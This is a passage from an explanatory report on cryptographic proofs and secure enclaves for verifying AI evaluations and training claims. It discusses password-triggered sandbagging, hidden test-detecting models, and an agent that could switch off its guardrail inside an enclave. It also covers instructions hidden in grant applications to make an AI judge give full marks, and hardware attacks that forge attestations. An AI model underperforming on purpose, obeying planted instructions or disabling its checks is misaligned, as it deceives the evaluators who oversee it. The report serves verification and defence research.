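Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so each one reveals a little about the model's weights. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights completely. At one proof per question, that is only 19 tests of 1,000 questions, so Sable is meant for open models rather than secret ones. Buyers should check specifically for zero knowledge, because people often call a proof zero-knowledge when it is merely short (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026).

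FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, and hides the model's weights but not its architecture, which is the plan of its layers. Anthropic also warns that the time a proof takes could leak information about the weights. The team wrote a machine-checked proof that the protocol is sound, but does not guarantee that its paper, the machine-checked version and the fast code match. The forgery of Google's proof exploited that kind of gap between an intended check and the actual program.

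### The cost of 1,000 questions

By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the single token that follows a text. That is enough for a multiple-choice test in which the model answers with one letter. If each question takes up the full 1,024 tokens, the calculation for a model like Maverick is:

- 1,000 questions × 1,024 tokens = 1.02 million tokens
- 1.02 million ÷ 110 tokens a second = 9,300 seconds, or 2.6 hours on one H100
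- 39 minutes to commit to the weights, which the developer does only once for about 16 million requests.

The total is about $10, assuming a price of $3 per GPU-hour. The proofs would occupy 18.8 GB, and checking them would take 4.7 hours on a processor running 24 threads.

A test of a frontier model would cost more, because such models may be larger and write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Developers rarely publish the sizes, so suppose that each token uses 100 billion parameters and each answer takes 10,000 tokens. Solberg puts FlashProve's cost at 0.56 trillionths of a second per active parameter and token. The test would then take

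10¹¹ parameters × 10⁷ tokens × 0.56 × 10⁻¹² seconds = 560,000 seconds,

or 156 GPU-hours, which would cost about $470. At zkLLM's speed it would have cost about $25,000. No available system could actually run this test, since FlashProve can't handle texts that long and Sable would leak the weights, but the estimate suggests that money is no longer the main obstacle.

Tests in which a model works on a task for hours are harder. At a million tokens per task, the same formula gives $47,000, but the true cost would be much higher because a model compares each token with all the earlier ones. A text 100 times as long therefore requires about 10,000 times as many comparisons.

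Step 4 of the procedure also needs more work. A FlashProve verifier sees each question and answer, so the 1,000 proofs would expose the test. To publish only the total, the developer would have to prove in zero knowledge that it holds 1,000 valid proofs and that the answers earn the stated grade. Only the hashing part of such a system exists so far. Solberg, who built it, estimates that hashing would add about 6% to the computation needed for a proof.

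Checking only a sample of the computation takes less work. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method in which the prover commits to all the intermediate values and opens those along a path through the network. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes 12. But the prover has to reveal the weights on the path, so the method suits a model whose owner can accept disclosing some of them.

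### High scores and low scores

A high test score is better evidence that a model has an ability than a low score is that it lacks one. If a model answers 900 of 1,000 new questions correctly, it can answer such questions. If it answers only 300, it might do better with different instructions, other tools or more attempts, and the developer may not have tried very hard to get good answers. A regulator worried about misuse wants to know that no prompt would do better, and no single test can show that.

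The model may also be underperforming on purpose. Suppose a developer trains a model to guess on biology questions unless the prompt contains a password. On 1,000 questions with four choices each, guessing gives about 250 correct answers, with a standard deviation of about 14. A score of 150 would be suspicious, because a model has to know many of the answers to avoid them so often, but a score of 250 is what we would expect from a model that didn't know the answers. A proof of that score would be valid, and outsiders couldn't search the weights for signs of the trick because the weights are secret.

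The verifier can make a low score more convincing by choosing the instructions herself and allowing many attempts. She could also require the developer to train the committed model briefly on practice questions, prove that this training took place, and then test the model again. If the score stays low, a simple lack of effort is a less likely explanation, though a password trick might survive the training.

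Jin and colleagues describe a similar gap for guardrails, which are programs that check a model's answers for harmful content. Their method proves that a particular guardrail ran. But the content filter they tested, Llama Guard 3, recognised only 54% of the unsafe examples, and a dishonest developer could test against the public filter repeatedly until its model got past it. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising such a proof as evidence of safety.

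### Is it the model that people use?

A proof of a model's test score covers only the committed weights, so the developer might still sell a different model. With FlashProve, the developer can attach a proof to each reply, and customers can compare it with the commitment from the test to check that the model is the same.

Proving every reply would take 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as producing it normally. The company could instead sign all its replies and let customers demand a proof for one in every 1,000, which would add between 7% and 9% to its normal GPU time. If 1% of the replies came from a cheaper substitute, 500 random checks would have a more than 99% chance of catching at least one.

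The company would also have to run the integer version for its customers. *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* (Ticong, eWeek) describes a comparison of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point software with the integer model's first choices. None of the replies matched at every token, although nobody had substituted another model. FlashProve has a looser check that tolerates some differences but leaves more room for tampering. Solberg wrote software that serves the exact integer version of Qwen2.5-32B. With 32 long requests at once, it produced 213 tokens a second, compared with 366 for a standard 8-bit version.

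These checks cover only the replies that customers see. A developer could use a more capable model internally and never prove anything about it. It could also give the tested model better tools after the test, and the weights would still match.

### Proving a training run

Training starts with random weights and adjusts them in many steps. In each step, the computer runs the model on a batch of examples, works backwards through the network to find how each weight contributed to the errors, and changes the weights slightly. A full proof has to cover every step and show that each one starts with the weights the previous step produced.

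Proving every step of a training run multiplies the computation required. Liang and colleagues cite Kaizen, a 2024 system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one step for VGG-11, an image-recognition network that is tiny by current standards. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take about 104 days. Another method takes around 100 hours to prove that a developer trained a small image model with a certain kind of privacy protection. Some earlier practical protocols could handle only logistic regression, a simple statistical model.

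The largest models in published proofs of training have about 13 billion parameters, and those proofs cover only fine-tuning, which is additional training of an already trained model. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves a less resource-intensive form of fine-tuning called LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small extra matrices. On one A100 GPU, proving the forward pass, backward pass and update took 122 seconds for a 3-billion-parameter model and 249 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter one. If these times are for a single step, as the three phases suggest, proving 1,000 steps of fine-tuning for the larger model would take about 69 hours. No published proof appears to cover training a large language model from scratch.

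The new systems for proving answers suggest how far away that is. Suppose a developer trains a model like Maverick on 15 trillion tokens, and that a training step takes three times as much work per token as answering. Even at FlashProve's speed, the proof would take

15 × 10¹² × 3 ÷ 110 = 4.1 × 10¹¹ seconds,

or about 13,000 GPU-years, at a cost of roughly $340 million. This is probably too low, because training needs more precise arithmetic than the 4-bit weights in Anthropic's test.

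Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by having the developer prove only the result of training. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor picks some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. The computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on the length of the training run. For a text of 512 tokens, the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. These figures come from timing the operations separately. Such a proof shows that a model is good at something, but not how the developer achieved this.

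### Proving that documents were left out

A developer may want to show that it removed hazardous documents before training. It can commit to its dataset and prove that the dataset contains none of the documents on a secret list. One method is to sort the hashes of all the documents in the dataset. If 19 and 31 are neighbours in the sorted hashes, then 25 isn't in the dataset. The developer proves that the hashes are in order and then, for each hazardous document, that its hash falls between two neighbours.

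An exact match misses a document with one changed word, as with the altered DNA sequences. The developer could instead prove that a classifier, a small model trained to recognise hazardous text, had examined every document, though the classifier will still miss some hazardous ones. At FlashProve's rate, the proof for a one-billion-parameter classifier and 15 trillion tokens would take about 270 GPU-years and cost about $7 million, far less than proving the training itself.

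Neither proof shows which data the model was trained on. Suppose a company commits to a dataset of ten million recipes and proves that none contains peanuts. It then trains its model on those recipes and on a separate folder of peanut recipes. The company's claim about the committed dataset is still true, but the model can now explain how to cook with peanuts.

To rule out the second folder, the company has to prove the whole training run, with every batch taken from the committed dataset. The run must also start from random weights generated from a public seed, since an existing model might already have been trained on the peanut recipes. For the same reason, proving only the fine-tuning isn't enough if the original model's training is unproved. Even a complete proof can't rule out that another model trained on the peanut recipes wrote some of the documents in the committed dataset.

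Proving a random sample of training steps takes much less computation than proving all of them, but it detects widespread use of forbidden documents better than use in only a few steps. For example, a developer could commit to the weights after each of 100,000 steps, and the verifier could then pick 500 steps at random for the developer to prove. If 1% of all steps used forbidden documents, the chance of missing all of them is 0.7%. If only one step did, the chance of missing it is 99.5%. This is a problem because a few steps may be enough to teach a model a short hazardous fact.

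An auditor could also test the finished model for signs that it was trained on the documents. Liang and colleagues mention a check in which the developer proves how well the model predicts a particular text. Unusually good predictions suggest that the text was in the training data. Poor predictions are weaker evidence that the model lacks the information, because it could have learned the same facts from a paraphrase. The protocol also requires the developer to see the text, so checking for a hazardous text would mean giving it to a developer who may never have had it.

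### A secret training method

The developer in the earlier example has a secret training method that needs a tenth of the usual computing power. With current tools, the developer could prove that a finished model as large as Maverick gives good answers, but not that a model of that size was trained with so little computing power. A dishonest developer could therefore train the model in the ordinary way and claim to have used the new method.

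A small demonstration is more realistic. A developer could train a model the size of GPT-2 on 2.5 billion tokens with the secret method. If proving a training step takes three times as much computation as proving an answer, then at zkLLM's speed the proof would take about 7,800 GPU-hours and cost around $23,000. The comparison run with the ordinary method needs no zero-knowledge proof, because its recipe is public and anyone can repeat it. Nobody has published such a demonstration, and it would not show that the method works for large models.

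Whether the proof would protect the secret depends on the kind of method. The developer can hide a recipe for mixing data or a schedule of training settings in the witness, because these consist of data and numbers. A new network design or rule for updating the weights would appear in the proof circuit, which is public. FlashProve and *zkLLMPoT* both assume a public architecture, and their speed depends on circuits built for it. The developer could instead run the secret method as a program inside a zkVM, but that would be much slower.

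The figures in the statement also reveal information. From a proved tenfold saving, rivals learn that such a method exists and how much it is worth spending to find it. If the developer also publishes the model's accuracy, rivals can test their own ideas against it. Google's limits on qubits and gates gave its competitors a target of this kind.

Further details narrow rivals' search for the developer's secret. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. If the developer reports 6 × 10²² operations for a model with 10 billion parameters, rivals can work out that it used a trillion tokens. If an ordinary model of that size and quality needs ten trillion, they know that the secret is a way to learn more from each token and can stop looking for more efficient arithmetic.

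The developer can reveal less by proving a looser claim, for example that the saving is at least twofold, without stating the model's size. This may be enough for a government that wants to know whether its limits on computing power still work. Rivals would still learn that an improvement exists, but a rival that achieved a twofold saving could not tell whether it had matched the developer's.

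## Letting an enclave examine the content

With the zero-knowledge proofs described so far, a developer has to see the test questions before it can prove its model's score. An enclave can hold the model and the questions together, so the developer never sees the test and the evaluator never sees the weights. It also runs ordinary software at close to normal speed. But both sides have to trust the chip and the company that made it.

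*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) introduces the idea with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that reads two numbers and names the owner of the larger one. One of them starts an enclave with this program, both check that the enclave is running it, and each sends in their balance. The program announces the answer, deletes everything and shuts down.

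An AI evaluation follows the same procedure:

1. Both sides inspect the examining code and agree to it. The code determines what the enclave will calculate and who will receive the result.
2. One side starts the enclave, and the hardware produces an attestation, the signed report of which code is running.
3. Each side checks the attestation, then sends its secret in an encrypted form that only this enclave can read.
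4. The enclave runs the test and releases the agreed result, such as a single score.
5. The enclave shuts down, and the hardware destroys the key that encrypted its memory. Anything left in the memory chips is then unreadable.

Trask and colleagues write that the side that starts the enclave has only one special privilege, the ability to turn it off. A dishonest host that saw a bad score before the other side did could still turn the enclave off and blame a crash. The parties should therefore announce every run in advance and count a missing result as a failure.

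### From the chip's key to the code

Attestation relies on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip at the factory. The chip derives a private signing key from these numbers, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can then check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

The chip also needs to know what it is signing. When the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control. These hashes are called measurements. A simple version with three layers would be

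m₁ = H(firmware), m₂ = H(m₁, operating system), m₃ = H(m₂, examining program).

If someone changes one character of the operating system, m₂ and m₃ both change. The chip signs a report containing the measurements and a random number that the verifier has just supplied. The random number shows that the report is new. The report also contains a public key that the enclave created when it started, which the two sides use to encrypt their secrets. Without this key, a dishonest host could show them a report from a genuine enclave and direct their secrets to another machine.

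A measurement is useful only to someone who knows which code produces it. Developers can publish the source code in a form that always compiles to the same file, so anyone can rebuild it and compare the measurements. Trask and colleagues point out that one honest person who gets a different result can expose a substitution. But nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild the lowest layers of code, because AMD and Intel keep them secret.

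*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's enclaves, says users must trust that AMD has not built a back door into the chip, keeps its root keys safe and has no exploitable flaws in its firmware. The guide adds that attestation proves which code was loaded, but not that the code is correct. Google's faulty program for checking quantum circuits, for example, would have received a valid attestation.

Inspecting the code is harder when it contains trade secrets. Trask and colleagues would let a developer black out parts of its code if those parts use only functions from an agreed list, which would include multiplying two matrices but not opening a network connection. This stops the hidden code from sending the test questions out, but the developer could still rig the test, because code that only multiplies matrices could contain a second, less dangerous model that answers whenever a question looks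 like part of a test.

### From GPT-2 to Gemini

Large language models need graphics processors (GPUs), and Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU that could work as part of an enclave. An ordinary processor runs the operating system and the examining code, while the H100 does the model's arithmetic. The two chips have separate keys, so a verifier has to check an attestation from each.

In 2024, the non-profit group OpenMined tried this with the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial, which used public stand-ins for the secrets. The model was GPT-2, and the test was five rows from CAMEL-bio, a set of biology questions. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using fake versions of the model and the test. The two organisations then reviewed and approved the code, and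 the enclave ran it on an H100 in Microsoft's cloud. With everyone on the same call, this took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, added a way to connect the test to the model that customers use. Their enclave publishes a signed record that contains the score and the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. Later, a second enclave loads a model for customers only if the model's hash matches the one in the record. It signs each reply so that customers can check that the reply came from the audited model.

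They built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which had no GPU. To fit the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 into memory, they compressed each weight to 4 bits. They ran 500 prompts from each of three tests, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic language.

| | Processor with enclave | Processor without enclave | GPU without enclave |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
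| Price of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers, general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave roughly doubled the price, mainly because it required renting a larger machine. Schnabl and colleagues put the extra cost over a GPU at 21.7 times, but that figure is for the processor without an enclave. With the enclave, the ratio is 48. At 1.84 tokens a second, a 10-million-token test would take 63 days. The GPU scored higher mostly because it ran the uncompressed model. An audit of a compressed model can therefore underestimate what the full model knows, which is a serious weakness in a test for dangerous knowledge.

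The first evaluation with real secrets on both sides was announced on 27 August 2026 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). Two outside organisations tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without seeing its weights or showing Google their questions. AVERI, a research institute that audits AI systems, used prompts that the benchmark organisation MLCommons had withheld from all models. These covered cyberattacks, self-harm and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, among other subjects. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

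OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that Google could see neither the prompts nor the model's responses, but this assurance depends partly on trusting Google. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini's software contained too much private code to rewrite with functions from an agreed list, so nobody outside Google could inspect all of it. AVERI knew and accepted this. Outsiders also couldn't fully rebuild the operating system, and a Google service signed and checked the attestation. Outsiders who test a company's model online normally send the company their prompts in readable form. The enclave was a clear improvement on that, but it would not have satisfied an evaluator who suspected Google of cheating.

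Trask and colleagues published no scores or timings, but they cite Nvidia's figure of less than 5% for the slowdown from using an H100 enclave. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) cites a study that found a slowdown of at most 7%. At 7%, an enclave would add 42 minutes to a test that normally takes 10 GPU-hours, while proving the same work with FlashProve would take 720 to 940 GPU-hours. The slowdown for a complete evaluation may be larger than Nvidia's figure, since Schnabl and colleagues expected a GPU-enclave version of their system to still have an overhead of about five times.

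Model size is another limit. An H100 GPU has 80 GB of memory, so a model with a trillion one-byte weights would need at least 13 of them. Trask and colleagues plan to spread evaluations over many GPUs, but the team behind the 2024 pilot warned that the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal information about the model. NIST is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and plans to use the findings in voluntary standards.

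### "This code ran" and "the result is safe"

A system called proof-of-guardrail shows how little an attestation can prove. Jin and colleagues put a public guardrail in an enclave together with a developer's private AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks. The hardware signs a hash of each reply along with the measurement of the guardrail's code. They changed the guardrail in 10 trials, the attestation in 100 and the reply in another 100, and the check caught every change. Producing an attestation took about a tenth of a second, and running in the enclave slowed the agent and its guardrails by 25% to 38%.

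The guardrails themselves were much less reliable. Llama Guard 3 missed many unsafe examples, and 41% of its warnings were about safe text. A second guardrail, which looked for factual errors, missed 19% of the false statements. In both cases the user would have received a valid proof that the check had taken place.

The attestation also did not cover Llama Guard 3 or the agent's language model, GPT-5.1, because both ran on an outside company's computers. The enclave could prove that it had sent a request to the right address, but not which model had answered. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust such services. They also warn that the agent is not part of the measured code, so if the surrounding program has a flaw, the agent might be able to run commands inside the enclave and switch off the guardrail.

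### Putting an AI judge inside

An enclave could hold a more capable judge than a guardrail. No fixed test R can determine whether a laboratory protocol is dangerous or a research idea is new, but a language model can at least produce an assessment. It could read the secret inside the enclave, release a short verdict and then retain nothing of what it read.

This would also help with Arrow's paradox about selling information. Suppose a start-up is selling a secret training method that would be worth $10 million to a buyer if it works. Half of such methods work, so an uninformed buyer would pay at most $5 million, but the start-up wants $8 million. If the buyer inspects the method first, it can use what it learned and refuse to pay. Instead, the buyer could put an AI agent in an enclave with permission to spend $8 million. If the agent is convinced that the method works, the enclave exchanges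 the money for the method. Otherwise, the enclave erases the agent's memory, and the buyer learns only that there was no deal.

Schlegel and Sun study such arrangements with game theory, which normally assumes that players remember everything they have seen. They imagine that a player can take a pill, in view of the others, to forget chosen facts. In one of their examples, an American spy wants to sell a list of agents' names to Moscow. The KGB won't pay for names it hasn't checked, and has no reason to pay once it knows them. The sale becomes possible if the KGB can credibly promise to forget the names unless it buys them. People can't credibly promise to forget, and ordinary software might keep a hidden copy, but an enclave can enforce the promise. The same technology could therefore also help people sell secrets that should not be sold.

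In 2025, Stephenson and colleagues proposed a related arrangement called NDAI agreements. Schlegel and Sun describe these as nondisclosure agreements for dealings between AI agents, and note that it is still hard to ensure that the parties comply and that nothing leaks.

### A judge that errs or obeys the document

Mistakes by the buyer's agent affect the price. If the agent misjudges 10% of the methods that work and 10% of those that don't, then 90% of the methods it buys will work. Its purchases are worth $9 million on average, so the buyer still gains from paying $8 million for each. At an error rate of 30%, the average value falls to $7 million and the buyer loses money at that price.

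The judge's mistakes matter more when few claims are genuine. Suppose that one in 100 people who claim to have found a dangerous new method is right, and that the judge is correct 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 claims, it will confirm 9 of the 10 genuine ones and 99 of the 990 false ones, so only about 8% of the confirmed claims are genuine. Human experts make mistakes too, but they can compare notes afterwards, while a judge that no longer has the evidence can't explain its verdict.

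The secret document can also contain instructions to the judge. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) examines this problem for public agencies that use a language model to help assess grant applications. An applicant could use white text or a file's properties to hide a sentence telling the model to give full marks. Bicakci's design converts every application to plain visible text, searches it for wording that resembles an instruction, and records anything suspicious for auditors. It keeps the model and the marking scheme secret from applicants. The model runs inside an enclave, which signs a record linking the original file, the converted text, the model and the score. Bicakci cautions that the record doesn't certify that the model made a good decision.

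Unlike a grant applicant, a prover using an enclave is entitled to inspect the judge before sending it her secret. If the judge is a public model, she can run her own copy and try thousands of wordings until one fools it. The verifier can make this harder by sending some of her instructions to the enclave encrypted, after the prover has committed to her document. The prover then has to accept a judge she hasn't fully inspected, so the form of the result must be fixed in advance. The verifier should also limit resubmissions. If a false claim has a 10% chance of passing each time, it has an 88% chance of passing at least once in 20 independent attempts.

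### How much a short verdict can leak

The prover has the opposite worry, which is that the judge's answer will give away the secret. There is a simple upper limit. If the result is k bits long, it can take at most 2ᵏ different values. Let p′ be the chance that the verifier guesses the secret after seeing the result. Without seeing it, she could pick one of the 2ᵏ values at random and carry on as if it were the result. She would pick the right one at least once in 2ᵏ attempts, so her chance p of guessing the secret without any help is at least p′/2ᵏ. Rearranging gives

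p′ ≤ 2ᵏ × p.

A yes-or-no verdict can therefore at most double her chance. After n runs, the limit is 2ⁿᵏ.

Suppose PaperView, the imaginary document viewer, has 5,000 functions and the flaw is equally likely to be in any of them. One yes-or-no answer raises the chance of guessing the function from 1 in 5,000 to at most 1 in 2,500. But if the verifier can choose the questions, she can ask whether the flaw is in the first half of the list, then keep halving the remaining list. Thirteen answers are enough to find the function, because 2¹³ is 8,192, which is more than 5,000.

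Longer answers are much riskier. A severity rating with four levels is 2 bits. An explanation of 3,000 characters is 24,000 bits if each character takes 8, which is enough to hold a small file that triggers the flaw. A verifier who wants that file could supply a judge that hides it in harmless-looking prose, so the prover should insist on a verdict from a short fixed list.

The limit applies to everything the verifier can observe, including how long the enclave takes. If the answer can arrive in any of 1,024 seconds, the delay can carry another 10 bits. The enclave should release every answer at a fixed time, even when the program crashes. The prover can count the runs because the enclave doesn't store her secret between them, so she has to send it again each time. She should add up the runs for all verifiers, since they may compare answers.

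Counting bits measures how much information gets out, not how much harm it does. If a rival already suspects that a certain method works, a single "yes" may be all they need.

### Attacks on the hardware

The discussion so far has assumed that the enclave works as its maker promises. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, calls enclaves critical to modern cloud computing but says they "of course" have vulnerabilities. Researchers published three attacks in 2025 that require physical access to the machine, and another in 2026 that uses only software.

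| Attack | What the attacker needs | Chips affected | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical access and a custom device | Intel, third-generation Xeon | Power to read and change the enclave's memory; attestation keys |
| WireTap (2025) | Physical access and a device | Intel, third-generation Xeon | Some of the data in memory; attestation keys |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment | Newer Intel Xeon chips and AMD chips | Secret keys from the enclave; attestation keys |
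| EPYC Milan attack (2026) | Software only | AMD EPYC Milan | The seed for the chip's attestation keys |

Intel describes the first two attacks, Battering RAM (from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham) and WireTap (from Georgia Tech and Purdue University). The WireTap researchers then extended their work to newer machines and called the result TEE.fail, which they say hobbyists could carry out with second-hand equipment. According to SecurityWeek, the stolen keys also undermine Nvidia's GPU enclaves, because an attacker can run an AI model with no protection and still present a valid attestation.

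All four attacks threaten attestation, and a forged attestation soon breaks secrecy too. An attacker who holds a chip's signing key can write a report for an enclave that doesn't exist and put her own public key in it. The report passes the other side's checks, so the other side encrypts its secret with the attacker's key. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, reports that the TEE.fail team forged an attestation in about 15 minutes, and that it passed at Intel's highest level of trust even though its measurements were nonsensical.

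Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are outside what its enclaves are meant to resist. AMD takes the same view, and SC Media reports that neither company plans a fix. That position is reasonable for a customer whose machine is in a guarded data centre, but it doesn't help when the machine's owner is the person with a motive to cheat. AMD has addressed an older physical attack called BadRAM. Its firmware now runs a check when the machine starts, and the attestation shows whether the check was completed.

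*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) presents the software attack, which extracts the seed from which EPYC Milan chips derive their signing keys. AMD ties these keys to the chip's firmware version so that a machine with old, vulnerable firmware can't report a newer version. Someone with the seed could probably calculate the key for any version and report a false one, so a verifier can't rely on the reported version alone for these chips.

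An attacker who steals a key from one chip can use it anywhere to sign false reports for an enclave that does not exist. Verifiers can limit the damage by accepting reports only from specific chips whose locations they have confirmed. The attacker then has to break into one of those machines instead of buying a similar one and extracting its key elsewhere.

### Who should hold the machine

If the prover is suspected of cheating, she should not have sole control of the machine. If she stole its signing key, she could sign any score she liked, and she might also read the verifier's questions. If the verifier holds the machine, a forged score would mislead only her and the people who rely on her. But the verifier could try to extract the prover's secret, which may be a set of weights or a dangerous protocol that she should never have.

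A cloud company with no connection to either side is a sensible choice for most evaluations. Trask and colleagues explain that the guarantees are meant to hold unless the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer work together. Amazon both makes the Nitro chips and runs the cloud, so Nitro's users rely on one company. In the Gemini pilot, Google developed the model, ran the cloud and checked the attestation. A regulator investigating Google would need another company's cloud and an independent check of the attestation.

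The two sides could also repeat the test on chips from different manufacturers. Schnabl and colleagues note that this makes a false result harder to produce, since someone faking the result would have to break both systems. But it also makes a leak easier, because a spy has to break only one. Repetition therefore suits a test whose questions and model could leak without disaster, and suits a weapons protocol poorly.

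For the most dangerous secrets, the parties could borrow a method from arms control and put the machine in the prover's building under the verifier's guard. The verifier would buy several identical machines, so the prover could not steal a key in advance. The prover would pick one for the test and take the others apart to look for tampering. Staff from both sides would watch the chosen machine during the run, and the prover would keep or destroy it afterwards so the verifier could never examine it for traces of the secret.

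## Deciding who should see the proof

Even if a proof hides its secret perfectly, the statement it proves can do harm. Suppose a locksmith proves, without showing how, that she can open a popular bicycle lock in under ten seconds without a key. Owners learn that they need a better lock, but thieves also learn that this one has a weakness worth looking for. They can infer from the short time that the method involves neither a drill nor patient picking, and they know that the locksmith is someone they could bribe for it.

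Google's 2026 announcement about its hidden quantum circuits revealed the same kinds of information. Competitors learned that better circuits existed, how many qubits and gates the circuits needed, and which team had them.

### Matched in two months

Google published its limits at the end of March 2026. By 1 June, Schrottenloher had described circuits of similar size in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026) and released the code that builds them.

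| Circuit for one point addition | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---:|---:|
| Google, few qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Schrottenloher, few qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Google, few gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, few gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |

His circuits need about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and about a tenth fewer gates. For a complete attack, the low-gate version would take about 58 million Toffoli gates, compared with 64 million for Google's. He tested his circuits on 10,000 random inputs, slightly more than Google used.

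Schrottenloher credits the main idea to an earlier paper that Gidney and other members of Google's team published a few months before the announcement. The most resource-intensive part of point addition involves dividing one unknown number by another. Circuits usually do this with a version of Euclid's algorithm that keeps two pairs of numbers and changes both at every step. In the earlier paper, the circuit works through the first pair alone and records each step in a compact list. It then repeats the listed steps on the second pair. The computer doesn't have to hold both pairs at once, so it needs fewer qubits.

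The earlier paper was about a different quantum algorithm, but both algorithms depend on multiplication. Gidney writes that the team knew anyone could uncover the secret by reading its previous work and didn't expect the secret to last the year.

### Gidney's objections

Gidney gives three reasons why he expects such proofs to fail even without a clue of this kind.

One risk of withholding a result is that people become curious about it, as they did about *Spycatcher* when the British government tried to ban it. Quantum computing is a small field, and Gidney thinks a famous secret could easily lead a hundred times as many people to work on a problem.

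Another risk is that knowing a solution exists can be enough for someone to find it. Gidney's example is George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he mistook them for homework. A researcher who thinks there is only a one in ten chance that a better circuit exists may not want to spend six months looking for it, but after seeing a proof, she would know that the search can succeed.

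Finally, a proof exposes the holder of the information to pressure, because criminals and governments learn whom to threaten. Gidney says it would be idiotic to announce that only you knew a quantum attack that needs far fewer resources if machines that could run it already existed.

He concludes that these proofs have negligible benefits and that "we should just publish openly". Two months earlier, Babbush and Neven, who lead the research he contributed to, had urged other teams to copy Google's approach.

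### Did the announcement give the secret away?

The key technique was already public, which weakens the case as evidence for Gidney's objections. Nobody can tell how long the secret would have lasted if Google had announced the same figures without having published the technique.

Schrottenloher, the first person to match the circuits, also wasn't a newcomer. Ivezic (2026), in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, points out that he had already co-written a paper on attacking elliptic curves with very few qubits. He might have tried to improve the gate count even without Google's announcement. Other people were working on the problem too. Trail of Bits mentions that five researchers released a more compact method for division only days after Google's paper, probably too soon for it to be a response.

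The announcement did help Schrottenloher choose a direction. He notes that Google openly stated in its paper that it used the standard form of Shor's algorithm, not a newer compressed form that saves qubits but needs far more gates. Google had considered such disclosures harmless, but they let a competitor rule out the alternatives.

The evidence for the effect of attention is better for the period after June. Gidney writes that people were setting up a contest on this problem as a direct result of Google's paper. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes what was probably the same contest, in which more than 100 participants and their AI agents competed to improve a circuit for point addition. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation, a co-author of Google's paper, helped organise it.

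The contest scored each circuit by multiplying its qubits by its Toffoli gates. Google's low-gate limits give a score of 2.99 billion. The contestants started from a circuit that scored 10.75 billion and had lowered the score to 1.50 billion by 26 July. Comparing that score with Google's isn't fair, because the contest gave an ordinary computer one of the two points in advance. Long and colleagues therefore adapted the best circuit to the real task. The adapted version needs 1,162 qubits and 1.68 million gates, so its score is still about a third below Google's. A second paper, *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026), reports that a repaired circuit also stays below Google's low-gate limits, but cautions that the two teams count resources differently.

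The circuits also make more mistakes than the contest's tests detect. The adapted circuit gave a wrong answer on about 0.19% of 100,000 random inputs. A circuit with that error rate would pass 9,024 random tests only about once in 31 million attempts. But as with Google's proof, contestants could change irrelevant bytes until they got a favourable set of tests. About half of the accepted changes that Long and colleagues audited included a new choice of tests.

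Attention brought in people who could refine the circuit, but the history of the entries supports the view that the published technique mattered most. Contestants used an older method of division to reduce the number of qubits from 2,715 to 2,002. They then adopted the record-and-replay technique, which Google's researchers had published themselves, and reduced the number to 1,168, the largest improvement in qubits.

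The contest also shows a drawback of making claims that a machine can check. Google's claim was precise enough for a program to test, so other people could score their own attempts the same way and let AI agents try thousands of changes. As these agents improve, a secret that is safe only because nobody has made the effort to work it out will last less time.

An earlier announcement also gave clues. On 16 October 2017, researchers announced that a software library from the chipmaker Infineon produced weak RSA keys, and said how much computing time an attacker needed to break one. They saved the full details for a conference in November. Twenty days after the announcement, Bernstein and Lange (2017) published *Reconstructing ROCA*, a case study of how quickly someone could develop the attack from the limited disclosure. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, notes that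 an independent team used the summary details to build a more successful attack than the original.

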